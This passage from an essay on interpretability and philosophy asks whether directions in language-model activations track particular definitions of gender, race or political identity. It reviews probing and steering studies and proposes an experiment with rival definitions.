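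This argument is too quick, because the source of a model's information does not settle what the information is about. Someone who has learned about Saturn only from books still has beliefs about Saturn. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) makes the related point that if representing is a matter of carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire, nothing special prevents a language model from representing the world. The witch example shows that a direction can follow a practice when there is no category behind it, but not that it must do so when there is one. If Ásta is right that a gender is a status other people confer, representing the practice may amount to representing the category.

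The conflict would also disappear if a model had different directions for different definitions. Haslanger doesn't claim that people mean one thing by "race", and she allows that both manifest and operative concepts can vary with context. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of methods for reading and changing activations, warns that a feature may have no single representation. The idea of several directions also fits well with Nguyen and Tan's finding that Gemma 2B represents racial names and racial labels at least partly differently.

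The evidence on gender is less favourable. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) compared prompts in which gender is part of a word's meaning, as in "sister", with prompts that depend on a stereotype, as in "nurse". For each kind, they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of components and connections that reproduced at least 80% of the model's behaviour. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for inferring gender from stereotypes worked as well as the whole model when the prompts contained pronouns instead. Ablating the neurons most responsible for stereotypes also made models much worse at matching words such as "woman" with "she".

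A circuit includes everything the model needs to process a question and produce an answer, so two kinds of gender information could share a circuit and still have separate directions within it. *Dual Debiasing* (2025) suggests some separation is possible. Its method for removing stereotypes from Llama 2 largely preserved gender that is part of a word's meaning, with a slight increase in bias. But stereotypes and word meanings are not rival definitions of a woman, and neither paper tested disputed cases.

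Finally, asking whose definition a direction follows could be a category mistake. Gilbert Ryle used this term for treating something as the wrong kind of thing, as when a visitor who has seen the colleges and libraries asks where the university is. On this view, a direction does a job inside a computation and is not the kind of thing that can follow a definition of "woman". The main premise comes from *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, in which Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, paraphrases Wittgenstein to say that the meaning of a feature is its use in the network.

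The premise doesn't show that the question is always mistaken. How a model uses a direction could support one definition over another, for instance if changing the direction altered the model's answers about people whose classification is disputed exactly as the identity rule predicts. Smith doesn't claim otherwise, and accepts that many directions seem to represent simple properties of the input.

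### The strong feature hypothesis

Smith criticizes the combination of two assumptions. The first is the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that all or nearly all the features a model uses are directions. The second is that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand on its own. Together, they imply that a long enough list of directions would describe a model completely.

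Smith doubts that there is a natural list of simple concepts for directions to match. "Dog" could equally be a simple concept or a combination of all the breeds, and it is unclear whether "greyhound" is simpler or more complex. Some directions may also stand for nothing outside the model, like the counter in a program that repeats a step ten times, which makes sense only to someone who understands the program. Even a direction with a recognisable meaning may have different roles in different places. In small models, Smith found features that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural in one circuit, although the texts that most strongly activated them suggested something narrower.

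Of Smith's arguments, the most important for social categories comes from Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A chess program can move its knights correctly without containing a statement of how knights move, because the rule may exist only in the combined effect of many parts. Similarly, a model might classify the 980 undisputed people through separate associations with names, pronouns and occupations. It would then behave as though it had a definition of "woman", but might contain nothing that settled the 20 disputed cases.

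One reader of the essay argued that we should expect directions wherever a layer combines properties and makes decisions about them, because a decision boundary has a direction at right angles to it. Smith agreed that such theoretical arguments exist but thought the many directions researchers had already found were better evidence. Another reader noted that, with current methods, researchers may be unable to tell whether a model doesn't represent everything as directions or does so with directions people can't interpret.

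Language models seem unlikely to represent gender only tacitly, because a single score predicted the labels of first names so well in An and colleagues' study. But a model can have an explicit direction for the usual cases and still have no rule for the unusual ones.

### Does a direction keep its meaning when the viewpoint changes?

People who disagree about a category often disagree politically, and a language model can write from either side. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as an American liberal Democrat or as an American conservative Republican. They recorded the model's activations for 9,493 common words under each instruction. They also built 33 axes, such as good–bad and feminine–masculine, each by averaging the differences between ten pairs of opposites.

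With no instruction, a word's position between "liberal" and "conservative" had almost no relation to its position between "good" and "bad" (a correlation of 0.02). Words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" under the liberal instruction (a correlation of 0.75), as were words closer to "conservative" under the conservative instruction (0.79). The gender axis changed less. Its masculine end pointed slightly towards "strong" (a cosine similarity of 0.18) and "good" (0.11) under the conservative instruction, and its feminine end pointed slightly towards "us" (0.19) under the liberal one.

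Eight models changed in similar ways, with an average correlation of 0.84 between their patterns of change. These patterns also resembled the differences between word vectors trained on liberal texts and those trained on conservative texts (average correlation 0.64). The result is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one model.

The axes may still have kept their meaning. A liberal and a conservative can agree about who is a conservative while disagreeing about whether it is good to be one. On a structural theory of content, a direction may come to represent something slightly different when its relations to other directions change. On Harding's criteria, it could represent the same property as before if it carried the same information and the model still used it. Kozlowski and colleagues also took their measurements at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers, so some of the change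 may reflect the coming answer. When they averaged over the prompt's tokens instead, the pattern was nearly the same but the changes were about half as large.

In another experiment, they trained probes for truth and for moral acceptability on uncontroversial statements without a political instruction, then applied the same probes under both instructions. Accuracy on uncontroversial statements stayed high, except that one truth probe fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative instruction. But for moral positions that conservatives usually endorse, the median probability of "acceptable" was 3% to 21% under the liberal instruction, depending on the probe, and 67% to 97% under the conservative one. A fixed direction can therefore classify undisputed cases consistently while its classifications of disputed cases reverse. If gender directions behaved the same way, testing them on the 980 undisputed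 biographies would not reveal it.

A conversation can have a similar effect without any instruction to take a side. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 27B to distinguish factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. Before some of the training questions, they told the model it was "opposite day", so that the probes couldn't succeed just by detecting which answer the model would normally give.

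The researchers then replayed conversations in which a model discussed its own consciousness or came to describe itself as a god. The probe's scores for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, stayed roughly the same. Its scores for questions about the topic of the conversation reversed, so that answers the researchers counted as false now scored as factual. In a scripted argument between two models, the scores swung back and forth depending on which side was being played. Science fiction stories on related subjects had a much weaker effect, and the conversations also had a much weaker effect on the smallest model tested.

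Lampinen and colleagues think role-play explains these results better than a change in what the model believes. They also found that steering along the same direction could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation, so a direction's behaviour in one context is weak evidence about its behaviour in another. The results don't show that directions for gender, race or party would change too, because the study covered only a few conversations and its directions concerned facts and ethics.

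### A test with rival definitions

No published study appears to have trained probes on rival definitions of gender, race or political identity and compared them on the disputed cases. The closest study, *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026), had three models label the same texts with competing definitions in the prompt. It covered six concepts, including protest, terrorism and hate speech. One definition of protest, for example, excludes labour strikes.

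Switching definitions changed an average of 2.9% to 61.0% of the labels, depending on the concept and the model. Rewording a definition without changing its rule changed 1.4% to 22.2%. Switching always had the larger effect, by a factor of 1.8 to 7.0. The 61.0% figure is weak evidence about the definitions because it comes from one-sentence claims that lacked the facts needed to apply them, and the model gave nearly every claim the same label under most of the prompts. The other results show that models can follow different definitions on request, but not which definition a model follows when nobody supplies one, or whether its activations contain a direction for each definition.

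A test of the directions themselves could have five steps:

1. Choose two definitions and collect texts that contain the facts both require. A biography that mentions neither sex nor identity can't distinguish them.
2. Include several hundred disputed cases, and vary the wording so that no single term, such as "transgender", gives away the label.
3. Train a probe only on people about whom the definitions agree, then see which definition its answers match in the disputed cases.
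4. Train one probe on each definition's labels, this time including disputed cases, and test both on new ones.
5. Ablate and steer along each direction, and record how the model's answers about disputed people change.

The probe in step 3 shows which distinction the undisputed examples favour by default. The probes in step 4 show whether the activations contain enough information to apply each definition. Step 5 is necessary because the probes in both steps could succeed even if the model used neither definition. However, the probes' directions may not be the best ones to steer with. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* reports a mismatch for truthfulness and sentiment in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

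Existing studies offer some controls. Mamaev and colleagues' paraphrases show how much of a difference comes from wording alone. If annotators apply the definitions, the researchers could match the definitions in length, readability and number of examples, as *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) does. They could also keep each annotator's labels separate. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) describes a hate speech classifier with a separate output for each of 106 annotators on a shared BERT model. That study trained BERT along with the outputs, but a test of what a model already represents would have to leave the model unchanged.

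The results could favour some of the four answers over others. If two directions each changed the model's answers in the way a different definition predicts, that would be good evidence for several representations. If the answers instead matched what the biographies' writers called each person, even when the stated facts conflicted with that label, classification practice would be the better explanation. A direction that matched one definition in some conversations and the other in others would suggest that the question has no answer without a context. If a single direction matched the same definition across tasks, wordings and political viewpoints, researchers could reasonably say that the model follows that definition, though philosophers could still disagree about whether it is correct.
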